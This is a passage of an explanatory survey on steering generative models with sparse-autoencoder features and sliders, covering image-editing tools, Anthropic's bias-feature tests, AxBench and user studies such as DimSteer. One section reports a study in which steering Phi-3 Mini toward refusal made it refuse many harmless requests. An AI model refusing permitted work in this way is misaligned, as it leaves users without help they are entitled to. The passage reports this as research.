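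Other features represent very specific things, such as Munch's *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo, the Oval Office and Buzz Lightyear. Goodfire hadn't expected such specific features so early in the network, where it thought the model arranged images in general terms. The model does handle pictures of particular people that way, using generic face features in this block and adding the likeness later.

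Features for position were harder to label. One is active only in the four corners of a picture and another along its top edge. SDXL Turbo apparently uses such features to represent where each patch is. Goodfire made an icon for every feature by activating it with an empty prompt, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a label from three such pictures. For features that draw something recognizable, this should give better labels than those for text features, because Claude sees what the feature draws. But "the top edge" doesn't look like anything, so SDXL Turbo drew some object or texture and Claude described that. Goodfire acknowledged that the icons and labels for position features are often uninterpretable or misleading. A user who trusted one would be painting with a feature that helps organize the picture's layout, not the object or texture in the label.

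The position features also interfered with the factors, some of which appeared as stripes along the borders. Goodfire removed these features while computing the factors and put them back afterwards, which had no noticeable effect on the pictures.

The cat's head example shows why factors are useful. No single feature represents a whole cat's head, because the autoencoder learned separate features for details such as cat eyes, the fur around a cat's face and close-ups of cats. Painting with the factor, a particular blend of these features, produces a convincing head, but painting with only its strongest feature produces a strange creature. A panel with one slider per feature would therefore have no slider for a cat's head, and a user who searched the labels for one would probably pick the strongest feature and get the strange creature.

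Earlier versions of the app combined the canvas with an open text prompt. When someone painted one thing and typed another, the results were poor and hard to predict. After user testing, Goodfire limited the prompt to describing the style, which it says people enjoyed more. The company doesn't say how many people took part or what they did, so this is only slight evidence about users' experience of the tool. It is still useful to other designers because it suggests that text prompts and painted features work better when they control different parts of the result. Style was a sensible choice for the prompt because the composition block has little control over it. Goodfire expected that an autoencoder on a later block could control style too, which fits what Surkov and colleagues found about the style block.

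### Sliders attached to words

Later tools have mostly returned to using sliders instead of brushes, and to working on the prompt instead of inside the image generator. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, trained an autoencoder on the embeddings of 52,000 short texts covering 52 attributes of faces. The user names an attribute, such as a smile, and the program adds the features for that phrase to the prompt's embedding in the amount the slider sets. Earlier methods needed a separately trained slider for each attribute.

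*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) attaches the slider to a single word of the prompt. In a picture of a man and a woman, a user can make the woman laugh by editing the embedding of "woman" and make the man older by editing "man". The dictionary has 65,536 features. To find the ones for laughing, the program divides each feature's value in the prompt "a woman laughing" by its value in "a woman". A feature that goes from 0.1 to 4 scores 40, and one that stays at 5 scores 1. The program keeps the features with the highest scores, repeats this for 100 pairs of prompts, and extracts the direction the pairs have most in common.

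An autoencoder for prompt embeddings is easier to reuse than one for a generator's internal activations. Kamenetsky and colleagues' autoencoder works with any generator that uses the same text encoder, and they used it on both Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 without retraining. However, their formula decodes the edited features without adding back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so even with the slider at zero, the result is only a close copy of the original embedding.

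Kamenetsky and colleagues collected 390 judgements, each comparing their edits with those of another method. For overall quality, people preferred *SAEdit* in 70% to 93% of cases, depending on the rival. Participants saw finished pictures at three strengths but never moved a slider, so the study measured the quality of the pictures rather than the usefulness of the tool. Like the smile vector, the method can also change traits the user didn't mean to change. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the generator itself links these traits too closely for any autoencoder to separate them.

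A later comparison was less favourable to *SAEdit*. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) reuses the subtraction behind the font tool, with a language model supplying 100 pairs of example prompts, such as one with a smiling person and one with a frowning person. On the same generator, this method scored 0.38 for how far the edit moved the picture towards the requested change, against 0.18 for *SAEdit*. *SAEdit* was slightly smoother (0.36 against 0.39, where lower is better), largely because it often changed very little.

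Ekin and Gandelsman were testing their own method, and they included edits to the whole scene or its style, where *SAEdit* was weak. Kamenetsky and colleagues had concentrated on people. Even so, the result raises doubts about feature-based sliders. Anthropic's attribute vectors, built from one or two examples, had mostly performed worse than features, but the attribute vector built from 100 examples performed better, at least for images.

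Ekin and Gandelsman also automated the choice of strengths, which users of the text playgrounds had to find by trial and error. Their program generates about 14 pictures at different strengths and measures how different each looks from the next. It then adjusts the strengths until each step of the slider makes about the same visible difference, and cuts off the ends where the picture doesn't change or becomes incoherent. The search takes about 26 seconds per prompt.

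Some researchers kept the autoencoder but no longer relied on it to discover concepts. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argued that features learned without labels are especially muddled in image models, because a smile changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth. They used 1,000 pictures of each concept to learn which features to combine, then divided the change in the chosen attribute by the average change in all the others. The ratio was about 4.5 for smiling but only 1.06 for a big nose, so the nose edit changed other attributes about as much, on average, as it changed the nose. Both ratios were still better than those of the five editing methods used for comparison.

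El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, wrote the list of concepts before training, with entries such as blond hair, sitting or a coffee cup. Users can then remove a concept, insert one or swap two. Changing brown hair to blond worked in all of the more than 50 pictures the team inspected, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. Labels fixed in advance are much more dependable than labels guessed afterwards, but such a dictionary can't contain concepts its designers hadn't thought of, which the Distill authors had hoped for.

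According to *SliderEdit++* (2026), recent work has extended continuous control to instruction-based editing, in which the user types any change in ordinary words and sets its strength with a slider. This is a sensible combination because it is easier to describe a change in words than to specify its strength. In Ekin and Gandelsman's comparison, a slider of this kind produced the strongest edits, with a score of 0.75, though it ran on a more capable generator and was less smooth. Carter and Nielsen had predicted that the control would outlast the method behind it, and in image editing it seems to be outlasting the sparse autoencoder too.

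Painting with features has attracted less follow-up. In September 2026, *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* still listed painting on a diffusion model's internal feature maps as a research opportunity, without mentioning SAEPaint or Paint With Ember. It proposed that the prompt set the overall content and the brush strengthen or suppress concepts in chosen regions. Goodfire had tried a similar combination and dropped it after user testing, so anyone pursuing the idea should probably start from that result.

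### Why pictures are easier to handle than text

Goodfire gives three reasons for working with images: people need no special knowledge to judge a picture, they can judge it quickly, and pixels vary continuously while words don't. Speed probably matters most for direct manipulation. A user can drag a horse across a canvas and watch the result, but a user adjusting text with a slider would need a minute to compare two paragraphs at each setting.

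Pointing is also a natural way to show where a picture should change, because the top-left patch of the grid controls roughly the top left of the picture. Text has an order, but qualities such as formality or suspense aren't confined to one spot. Language models also write from left to right, so changing an early word can change everything after it.

Image and text tools also differ in what users can already do without them. Few people can draw a galloping horse, so a brush that paints horses gives most users a new ability. A slider for formality is an alternative to something users can already do, since anyone who can write can retype a sentence, and a word processor is already a direct-manipulation tool for text.

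These advantages have limits. Continuous pixels don't guarantee a gradual change in meaning, as the woman with the beard showed. People also miss errors they don't know enough to recognise, such as impossible rigging on a ship. Goodfire hopes to extend this kind of tool to genomes and to "painting" molecules, but nobody can tell at a glance whether a molecule has come out right. By the company's own reasoning, pictures are the favourable case, so success with them is weak evidence of how well the approach would work for genomes or molecules.

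### The missing comparison

Even for images, nobody has shown that painting with features works better than using ordinary editing tools. A user can already outline part of an image in an editor, type "a galloping horse" and have a generator fill it in. Goodfire reports no comparison with this method or any other editing tool. Surkov and colleagues compared their features with neurons and raw activations, which is useful to researchers but doesn't help someone choose software.

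Even a small user study can be useful. *Overpainting* (2026), which covers an editing method that doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, describes a study in which 11 people tried to reproduce target pictures by drawing masks. Each person used a simple two-level mask and a three-level one, in random order, with the same prompt and random noise. The session took less than 15 minutes, and people tended to prefer the three-level mask. The preferences of 11 people are weak evidence, but the design would suit Paint With Ember well. Participants could match one group of targets by painting factors and another by outlining and typing.

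The result would depend largely on the choice of targets. A user can easily put a horse in the left half of a field with an outline and two words, so the brush adds little there. The brush would have a better chance with a blend of two named things, such as a boat that is partly a sailboat and partly a ship, because the user can recognise the right blend but would struggle to describe it.

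## Experiments on whether the controls do what their labels say

To check a slider's label, researchers set the feature to several strengths, have the model answer the same questions at each one, and compare its answers with the unedited model's. Most of these experiments use language models.

### How far a slider can go

Five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic tested 29 features of the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with labels such as "Gender bias awareness" and "Left-wing political ideologies". The team steered with one feature at a time by addition, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. To check for damage to the model's abilities, it measured accuracy on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. To the team's surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features.

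A designer could give every slider the same endpoints if other features behaved like these 29, but these all concerned bias or politics, and the model had millions of others. Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a steered model writes.

A slider's safe range includes zero, where it does nothing, so a user needs enough room between the first visible effect and the first damage. There may be very little. In 2025, experimenters tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. They found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15, near the middle of the model, but no single strength suited both a question about the model's identity and a request for business ideas. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked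 for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly brought in the tower at 11.

The experimenters then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts and had a language model grade the replies. As the tower began to appear in the replies, they became less fluent and followed instructions less well. At higher strengths the tower disappeared, and the model wrote strings like "E E E E E". The best strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activation vectors, and only a narrow range around it worked well.

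That best strength was about twice the feature's highest recorded value, 4.77. Goodfire's preview stopped its sliders at the recorded maximum, so it would have limited this feature to about half the best strength. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature in Claude to 10 times its maximum, but in Llama, strengths above 20, or about four times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish. It is unclear why Claude tolerated so much more, though it was a much larger model and Anthropic had picked an unusually good feature.

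### What else moves

Anthropic also measured the effects of the 29 features within the safe range, and some matched their labels. Moving the "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and the left-wing feature lowered it by 47.

The same anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it didn't appear to be active on text about immigration. The feature whose label concerned immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. A user who wanted to change the model's answers on immigration would have had no reason to try the abortion slider, even though it had the larger effect.

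Anthropic suggested that the model may link the two concepts. This seems likely, since people who hold one of these views often hold the other, and the model learned from what people write. If so, the smile vector had the same problem, a correlation in the training data.

Turning the "Gender bias awareness" feature up from −5 to 5 raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. A user who wanted less biased answers would probably have turned this slider up and got answers that scored as more biased. The label describes the passages that activate the feature rather than its effect on the model's answers. Anthropic thought the steered model may have focused on gender so much that the test counted its answers as biased.

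Two other features worked better. Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" or "Neutrality and Impartiality" tended to reduce bias on all nine dimensions of the test. At a strength of 5, the first feature cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7% without making the model less accurate. These two would make useful sliders, but Anthropic found them by running every feature through every test, which a user can't do.

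Some of the smaller effects may be noise, because the team estimated each answer from only ten samples. The team also steered the model both while it processed the question and while it answered, so some side effects may come from the model misinterpreting the question.

Wrong or incomplete labels could explain part of the problems in the bias study, but not the results of *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, because O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) chose their feature without using labels. They wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, refuse harmful requests more often. They looked at which features were active while the model refused one such request, clamped the candidates at a high value, and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals.

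As intended, the feature made the model refuse more harmful requests, including some that came in several innocent-looking steps. But the model also refused many more harmless requests, and its factual recall and reasoning got worse, drastically so at the stronger of two settings. It never refused a question in the recall and reasoning tests, so the decline came from wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. A written instruction to consider safety also made the model refuse more harmless requests, but left its recall and reasoning almost intact.

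O'Brien and colleagues report a similar trade-off for Llama 3.1 8B in a poster about the same work. They suggest steering only when a request looks harmful, much as Ember could turn on a pirate feature only when whales were mentioned. This would protect ordinary conversations, but it suits a developer's safety rule better than it suits a slider, because a writer who turns up "formal" wants the whole document to be formal and would have to accept any factual errors that came with it.

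### A slider against a sentence

The erratic effects of features would not matter much if written instructions were just as erratic. In a small comparison, Anthropic was surprised to find that prompts about abortion and immigration had side effects comparable to those of features. Anthropic called the experiments limited, and they covered only those two topics.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran a much larger comparison, with 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the steering method tries to work in a given concept, such as baseball. For the prompting method, a language model turns the concept into an instruction and puts it in front of the request. A second language model then grades each reply 0, 1 or 2 for whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the original instruction,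 and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

*score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)*

If any grade is 0, the whole score is 0. A fluent poem that never mentions baseball scores 0, and so does a page of "baseball baseball baseball". A reply with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5.

Prompting averaged 0.894 and sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165. A reply scores 0 if any of its grades is 0, and otherwise scores between 1 and 2. So at most about 17% of feature-steered replies avoided a 0 on every grade, compared with at least about 45% of prompted replies.

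The Eiffel Tower experimenters used the same three grades on 400 prompts. Steering at the best single strength scored 0.44, while an instruction to mention the tower in every response scored 1.67. Their steering score was higher than Wu and colleagues', perhaps because they had picked a clear feature and tuned it carefully. The instruction also scored higher than in AxBench, and the gap between the two methods was wider.

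In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) examined whether steering could change the property a model uses to compare objects. They tested two Gemma models and one Qwen model on 2,500 questions comparing 46 round or nearly round objects, about half of them fruit and vegetables and the rest man-made. For example, they might ask whether a plum or a tennis ball is more like an orange, where the right answer depends on whether the comparison is by kind or by size. Without instructions or steering, the models judged by kind. Telling them which comparison to make gave more accurate answers than steering with autoencoder features or two other kinds of internal edit, and the pattern of answers was closer to people's.

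In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call prompting a somewhat unfair standard because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable for someone studying how features work, but prompting is the right standard for someone choosing a tool, because the reason it works well doesn't matter to them.

AxBench's more serious limitation is that it doesn't measure whether a slider helps the person using it. Its tasks add a concept, such as baseball, to a reply about something else, which few people want and anyone can ask for in the prompt. A slider might be most useful for adjusting something already in the text, such as how formal it is, until it looks right. AxBench has no such task, and its grades of 0, 1 and 2 are too coarse to register a small adjustment. A slider that helps writers could therefore get a low score, and a high score could go to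 one that is useless because a short request would reliably do the same thing.

The grader makes mistakes too. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave 0 for the requested concept to some replies that plainly included it or something very close to it. They also had some Danish undergraduates grade replies, and the students tended to give higher scores on some of the scales. The trial was small and gave no clear sign that the grader favours one steering method over another, so the ranking of the methods probably still holds.

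### Features that detect and features that produce

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels might have hurt the features' performance. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the underlying mistake was choosing features by what activates them. Some features mainly detect a concept in the text the model is reading, and others, the kind a slider needs, mainly make the model write about it.

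To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues first work out which words a feature favours. They take the feature's direction and pass it through the model's last step, which normally turns activations into a score for every possible next token. The 20 tokens with the highest scores make up the feature's list. They then compute two numbers:

- The **input score** compares the list with what activates the feature. They collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate it, note the token in each where it is most active, and count what fraction of those tokens are on the list.
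- The **output score** measures what happens when they turn the feature up. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", steer strongly, and look at which listed token the model now ranks highest as the next one. The score is roughly that token's probability, with a deduction if it ranks low among all the tokens in the vocabulary:

*output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability*

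The full definition subtracts the same quantity for the unsteered model, but after a neutral opening this is close to zero.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2, whose list consists of versions of the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At a medium strength, it did nothing useful to the sentence "She saw a". At a high strength, the model wrote "school school school". The feature apparently carries information about the previous word to later layers, so turning it up makes the model continue as if it had just read "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

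The usual labelling method would give the "primary" feature a good label but might well miss what the "hair" feature does. The few features that score highly on both measures can mislead in another way. One has "contact" at the top of its list and is active on that word, but when Arad and colleagues turned it up, the model kept writing "lenses".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models. Features in the early layers typically had high input scores, while those in the last third of the layers typically had high output scores. Features in the middle layers, where people have mostly looked for abstract concepts to steer with, tended to score low on both. When they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of the 20 listed tokens that appeared in a short steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This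 test is partly circular because the output score uses the same 20 tokens.

The AxBench test is more independent, because its grader looks for the labelled concept. The following scores are for the larger Gemma model at two layers:

| Method | Tested by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (a small set of extra weights, trained on examples) | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
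| ReFT-r1 (an edit trained on examples) | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Attribute vector | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder feature | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder feature, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is correct if the filtered features are compared with the original results. But their unfiltered features had already scored much higher than the original ones, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the grader is unstable.

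Filtering by output score also removes concepts. In the random sample, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. A designer could use the score to hide sliders that don't work, which would help users and takes only one run of the model per feature, but users would still have no working slider for the removed concepts. Because the score is based on a single next word, it probably suits "hair" better than "formal tone", which has no typical next word.

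### Labels from people's own tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels but not the autoencoders. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of feature and tag, they predicted that a post would have the tag if the feature was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They compared these predictions with the real tags.

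Jørgensen and Hansen scored each match with a version of the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose a feature picks out 100 posts, 80 of which have the baseball tag, and the forum has 160 baseball posts. Its precision is 80/100, or 0.8, and its recall is 80/160, or 0.5, so its F1 score is 2 / (1/0.8 + 1/0.5), or about 0.62. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the formula so that rare and common tags could be compared fairly, and kept the 50 best matches that passed further checks. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas they say Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features.

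On several forums, the relabelled features did about as well as LoRA on the AxBench test, far better than Wu and colleagues had found. Prompting still scored higher overall, and it improved too, probably because it is easier to write an instruction for a tag like "baseball" than for many automatic labels. The gap between features and prompting mostly closed on the grade for including the concept. The remaining gap was largely due to damage to the rest of the reply. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research than in products.

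These are the 50 best matches between features and popular tags, so a slider picked at random from a full dictionary would do worse. Still, a panel of 50 dependable topic sliders might be enough for some purposes. The method also requires text that people have already tagged, and people don't generally tag posts for qualities like irony or narrative tension.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen purely by what activates them steer well, whereas Arad and colleagues had concluded that activations have little predictive power. Like Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen removed features with very low output scores, but their results were only slightly worse without this step. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the two groups examined activations differently. Arad and colleagues looked at the single word where a feature is most active, and a feature that responds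 to one word may only be detecting that word. Jørgensen and Hansen required a feature to be active through much of a post. Such a feature probably tracks the post's topic, which is information the model also needs to write the next sentence.

Tests on image models also suggest caution about giving each feature a single label. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. They matched features to attributes that people had marked in pictures, then checked whether those features switched on or off when the attribute changed. Small groups of features matched the attributes better than single features did. "Striped belly", for example, might be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies.

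Larger dictionaries gave better matches but often responded less reliably to the change itself, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate size. The networks they studied included CLIP, for which Daujotas had trained a dictionary with 64 features for every number in the embedding. Klotz and colleagues tested only what features detect, whereas Daujotas's icons show what his features do.

### Adding or clamping

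The studies also differ on whether adding a feature or clamping it works better. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that adding a feature scored 0.165, while clamping it scored only 0.088. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping made more replies mention the tower without making them less fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen also got good results by clamping, on one of the Gemma models that Wu and colleagues used, so clamping can't be generally unsuitable for Gemma.

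The algebra narrows down the possible reasons, because at the same strength a clamp that keeps the reconstruction error differs from addition only where the feature is already active, and there it pushes less. If someone asks for business ideas, the two edits therefore start out the same and diverge once the model begins to write about the tower. The model's own words then activate the feature, and addition adds the full strength on top of that activation.

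The experimenters guessed that clamping helped by preventing this pile-up, which is consistent with the algebra. They also suggested that clamping might overcome other features that suppress the tower. That explanation is less consistent with the algebra, at least for a clamp that keeps the error, because such a clamp never adds more than addition does.

Differences in strength may explain the opposite result in AxBench. A clamp may need a higher setting than addition to have the same effect over a whole reply, so a comparison that doesn't tune each edit separately can make either one look better. Clamping has an advantage for sliders because the setting fixes the feature's value, whereas with addition the value can climb during the reply without the user moving the slider.

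### Several features at once

Bundling features, as Goodfire did with the cat's head, worked barely better than using a single feature in the Eiffel Tower experiment. The experimenters found 19 features for the tower in different layers and steered with eight of them, using an automatic search to set the strengths. Fluency improved, but the tower appeared slightly less often than with one feature. They suspected that the eight were near-duplicates, though the search may also have missed the best combination.

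Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, had much more success with bundles. The model had to write a question that would deepen a discussion, and the steering had to determine which of seven kinds of question it wrote, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. Morise collected at least 10,000 example questions of each kind and recorded how often each feature was active in them. A program then built a bundle one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that, combined with those already in the bundle, would bring the model's overall pattern of activity closest to that of the examples. Near-duplicates would add little under this rule, which may be why these bundles worked better than the eight tower features.

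On the larger Gemma model, with bundles of 100 features, steering worked better than a written instruction for five of the seven kinds of question while keeping the text fluent. For questions about implementation, every steered question was of the right kind, compared with 75% of those produced with the instruction. The instruction worked better for questions about criteria and slightly better for questions about consequences.

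This is the best result for autoencoder steering against prompting in these experiments, but the comparison favoured steering. Morise reports steering's best score from 34 combinations of strength and another setting at each of two layers, while the instruction had no similar settings to tune. The instruction succeeded only about a quarter of the time for questions about the scope of a claim, which suggests that the model misunderstood it. A user who kept getting the wrong kind of question would reword the request. As in the other experiments, steering too strongly made the text worse, and on Llama 3.1 8B this happened at lower strengths for questions about causes and evidence than for other kinds of questions.

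The task is also closer than AxBench's to something a person might want. However, a language model did the grading here too, and it judged whether a question was of the right kind, not whether it deepened a discussion.

Morise also built a bundle to make Llama's replies safer and looked at its ten most influential features. Four were obviously related to safety, such as by activating on "I cannot provide a". The other six activated on phrases like "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so someone searching a list of labels for "safety" would probably have missed them. A slider for the whole bundle could still have an accurate label, because the developer would name it after the examples used to build it, as with the font tool's serif control.

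## Studies of people using such controls

Six searches of a large preprint archive found no study comparing people who used sliders for sparse autoencoder features with people who prompted the same model, though one may have appeared elsewhere. Such a study could show whether sliders help people get what they want more easily, which could make them worth using despite their side effects.

Few studies of steering have involved users. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) knew of only two earlier studies that had measured anything about the people who received the steered output. In one, 190 people rated the emotion in texts that researchers had already steered. In the papers on image editing, too, people mostly judged finished results. For example, He and colleagues used such judgements to check whether their measure of precise editing agreed with what people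 see. These ratings don't test the slider itself. *Neural Transparency*, a 2025 paper on an interface that helps people who design chatbots anticipate how the chatbots will behave, leaves active steering by its users to future work.

### Researchers looking for features

The other study that Labarta and colleagues knew of was of ConceptViz, a tool for people who study language models. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) used the tool to explore a small Gemma 2 model with 26 layers and 16,384 features per layer, about 426,000 in all. A user types a concept such as "plant", and the tool suggests a better-worded query and shows which layers have the most features with similar labels. It then lays out one layer's features on a map. The user can pick a feature, see which words activate it, increase its strength and read what the model then writes.

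Twelve computer science students, all of whom had taken part in research on language models, tried ConceptViz. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a subject of their own. On five-point scales, their ratings averaged 4.58 for the steering view and 4.67 for willingness to use the tool again. The students evidently liked ConceptViz, but they had nothing to compare it with. Li and colleagues report ratings and comments, but not how many students found a suitable feature.

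In one of their worked examples, an expert looking for superheroes found two features with similar labels and tested both. One responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or to Sun Wukong, the monkey king of Chinese legend, so the expert concluded that it tracked characters from entertainment franchises. Few people would have thought to search for that category. But this is a single example chosen by the tool's makers, and nobody knows how often users make such finds. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) and *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrate other tools for browsing features, using only the researchers' own examples and no participants.

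Labarta and colleagues came closer to testing the sliders themselves. They asked eight machine learning researchers and engineers to correct two faults in CLIP. In one, writing on top of a picture made the model misidentify what was in it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model guess a lower-status job. Participants first saw only a list of the features that had most influenced the model's answer. Then they got a slider for each feature, which changes its value by multiplication:

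*new value = old value × (1 + m)*

The slider sets *m* between −1, which removes the feature, and 1, which doubles it. A feature that is off stays off at every slider setting, so users can only adjust what the model has already detected.

All eight people corrected both faults. One fixed the first by trial and error in four attempts, without working out what was wrong. Only one understood what the slider did. Four, all specialists, thought they were adjusting the model's weights. Seven valued the example images that showed what activates a feature, and four found the written labels confusing. Both findings support Daujotas's decision to give his features icons.

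The faults were easy to spot, so the perfect score is weak evidence about harder problems. Participants always used the sliders after the list, so they may have done better partly from practice. Nobody tried to correct the model by any other means. The study does show that people can use feature sliders to test a guess about a model, which is useful to researchers but different from writing or drawing.

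### How DimSteer finds its sliders

The fullest comparison between prompting and sliders that change a model's activations comes from DimSteer, the writing tool that Mallavarapu and Gu described in October 2026. Its sliders do not come from a sparse autoencoder. They come from principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, applied to 30 drafts of whatever the user has asked for. The program works as follows:

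1. The user types a request, and a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 different drafts in response.
2. For each draft, the program averages the activations at layer 21 over all the tokens. This gives one list of numbers per draft.
3. It finds the direction along which the 30 lists differ most, followed by two more directions at right angles to it and to each other.
4. A second model reads drafts from both ends of each direction and gives the direction a label of one or two words.
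5. The program drops any slider whose label nearly repeats another's and shows the rest beside the draft, with sample text for each end.

Suppose each draft had only two activations instead of thousands, and four drafts had the values (1, 5), (3, 6), (7, 8) and (9, 9). Their average is (5, 7), and subtracting it leaves (−4, −2), (−2, −1), (2, 1) and (4, 2). These points all lie on one line, so the first principal component is that line's direction, (0.89, 0.45). If the drafts at the low end were plain and those at the high end lurid, the second model might label the slider "Vivid". Real drafts don't line up this neatly, and the direction of greatest variation may mix several qualities.

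Moving a slider adds its direction to the activations at each new token, in proportion to how long the activation vector already is:

*new activations = old activations + length × (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃)*

Here *v₁* to *v₃* are the directions, each of length one, and *α₁* to *α₃* are the slider settings, which run from −1.5 to 1.5. At full strength, one slider therefore adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activations. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, steering worked best at about half the length of the activations. Mallavarapu and Gu chose their range by reading sample outputs, so the strength that works best may differ between the two models and kinds of direction.

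DimSteer avoids the search that made the feature playgrounds awkward, because it offers at most three sliders and picks them for the current text. Its labels should also be more reliable than most feature labels, since the second model compares drafts from the two ends of a slider and doesn't rely only on what activates a direction. The drawback is that the sliders change with every request, so a writer can't learn them the way a guitarist learns a guitar, as Lee hoped people would with such controls. Users can still add a missing control by naming it.

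### Sixteen people with and without the sliders

Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 people revise five short texts twice, once with DimSteer and once by typing instructions into a chat window. Half started with DimSteer and half with the chat window. The texts were descriptions of a night market and a thunderstorm, two workplace messages and one piece of each person's own choosing. Both interfaces used the same model and could highlight what had changed since the first draft. In the DimSteer sessions, people had to rely on its sliders, although the full tool also accepts written instructions. Participants rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7.

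| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median) | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success (median) | 6 | 6 |
| Time per task (mean) | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

All 16 people found the sliders less mentally demanding. They also made slightly more revisions in much less time, so each revision must have been quicker. People saw these benefits even though the sliders lacked Shneiderman's third property, an immediate visible effect. A new setting took about 15 seconds to produce a draft, so people spent roughly a third of each slider task waiting.

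The participants were less sure that they wanted the tool. Eleven of the 16 preferred the sliders overall, but a split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in five if people had no preference. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with the chat, and they split eight to eight on which they would rather use for their own writing. Those who chose the chat liked being free to explain exactly what they wanted, and several people asked for both at once. The ban on written instructions probably led some people to choose the chat over DimSteer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey that cites Carter and Nielsen's essay, had already suggested combining direct manipulation with text.

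People also noticed side effects. They mostly agreed that the labels described what the sliders did, with a median rating of 5. Their ratings of whether the sliders changed *only* what the labels described were not reliably above neutral, with a median of 4.5 and a range of 3 to 7. Thirteen people used the highlighting to check what had changed, and nine left it on throughout, which seems a sensible precaution with any of these controls.

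The result calls for caution because only the participants judged the finished texts, so some of the time saved may have come from accepting weaker writing. The task times are also oddly uniform for people who could stop whenever they were satisfied, ranging from 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with prompting and from 3.0 to 3.5 with sliders. Eleven participants were between 18 and 24, all participants had experience of prompting, and 13 used AI for writing every day. If anything, that experience should have helped the chat.

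The small model matters more because it may explain some of the frustration with prompting. Using it in both conditions makes the comparison fair, but a four-billion-parameter Qwen model follows instructions much less well than the chatbots people now use.

### Recognition against recall

Mallavarapu and Gu explain their result with an old principle of interface design, that people find it easier to recognise an option than to recall it. A menu works better for beginners than a command line because it lists the commands. With a chatbot, the writer has to notice that something is wrong with a draft, work out what it is, and find words for it, whereas a panel of sliders supplies some of those words.

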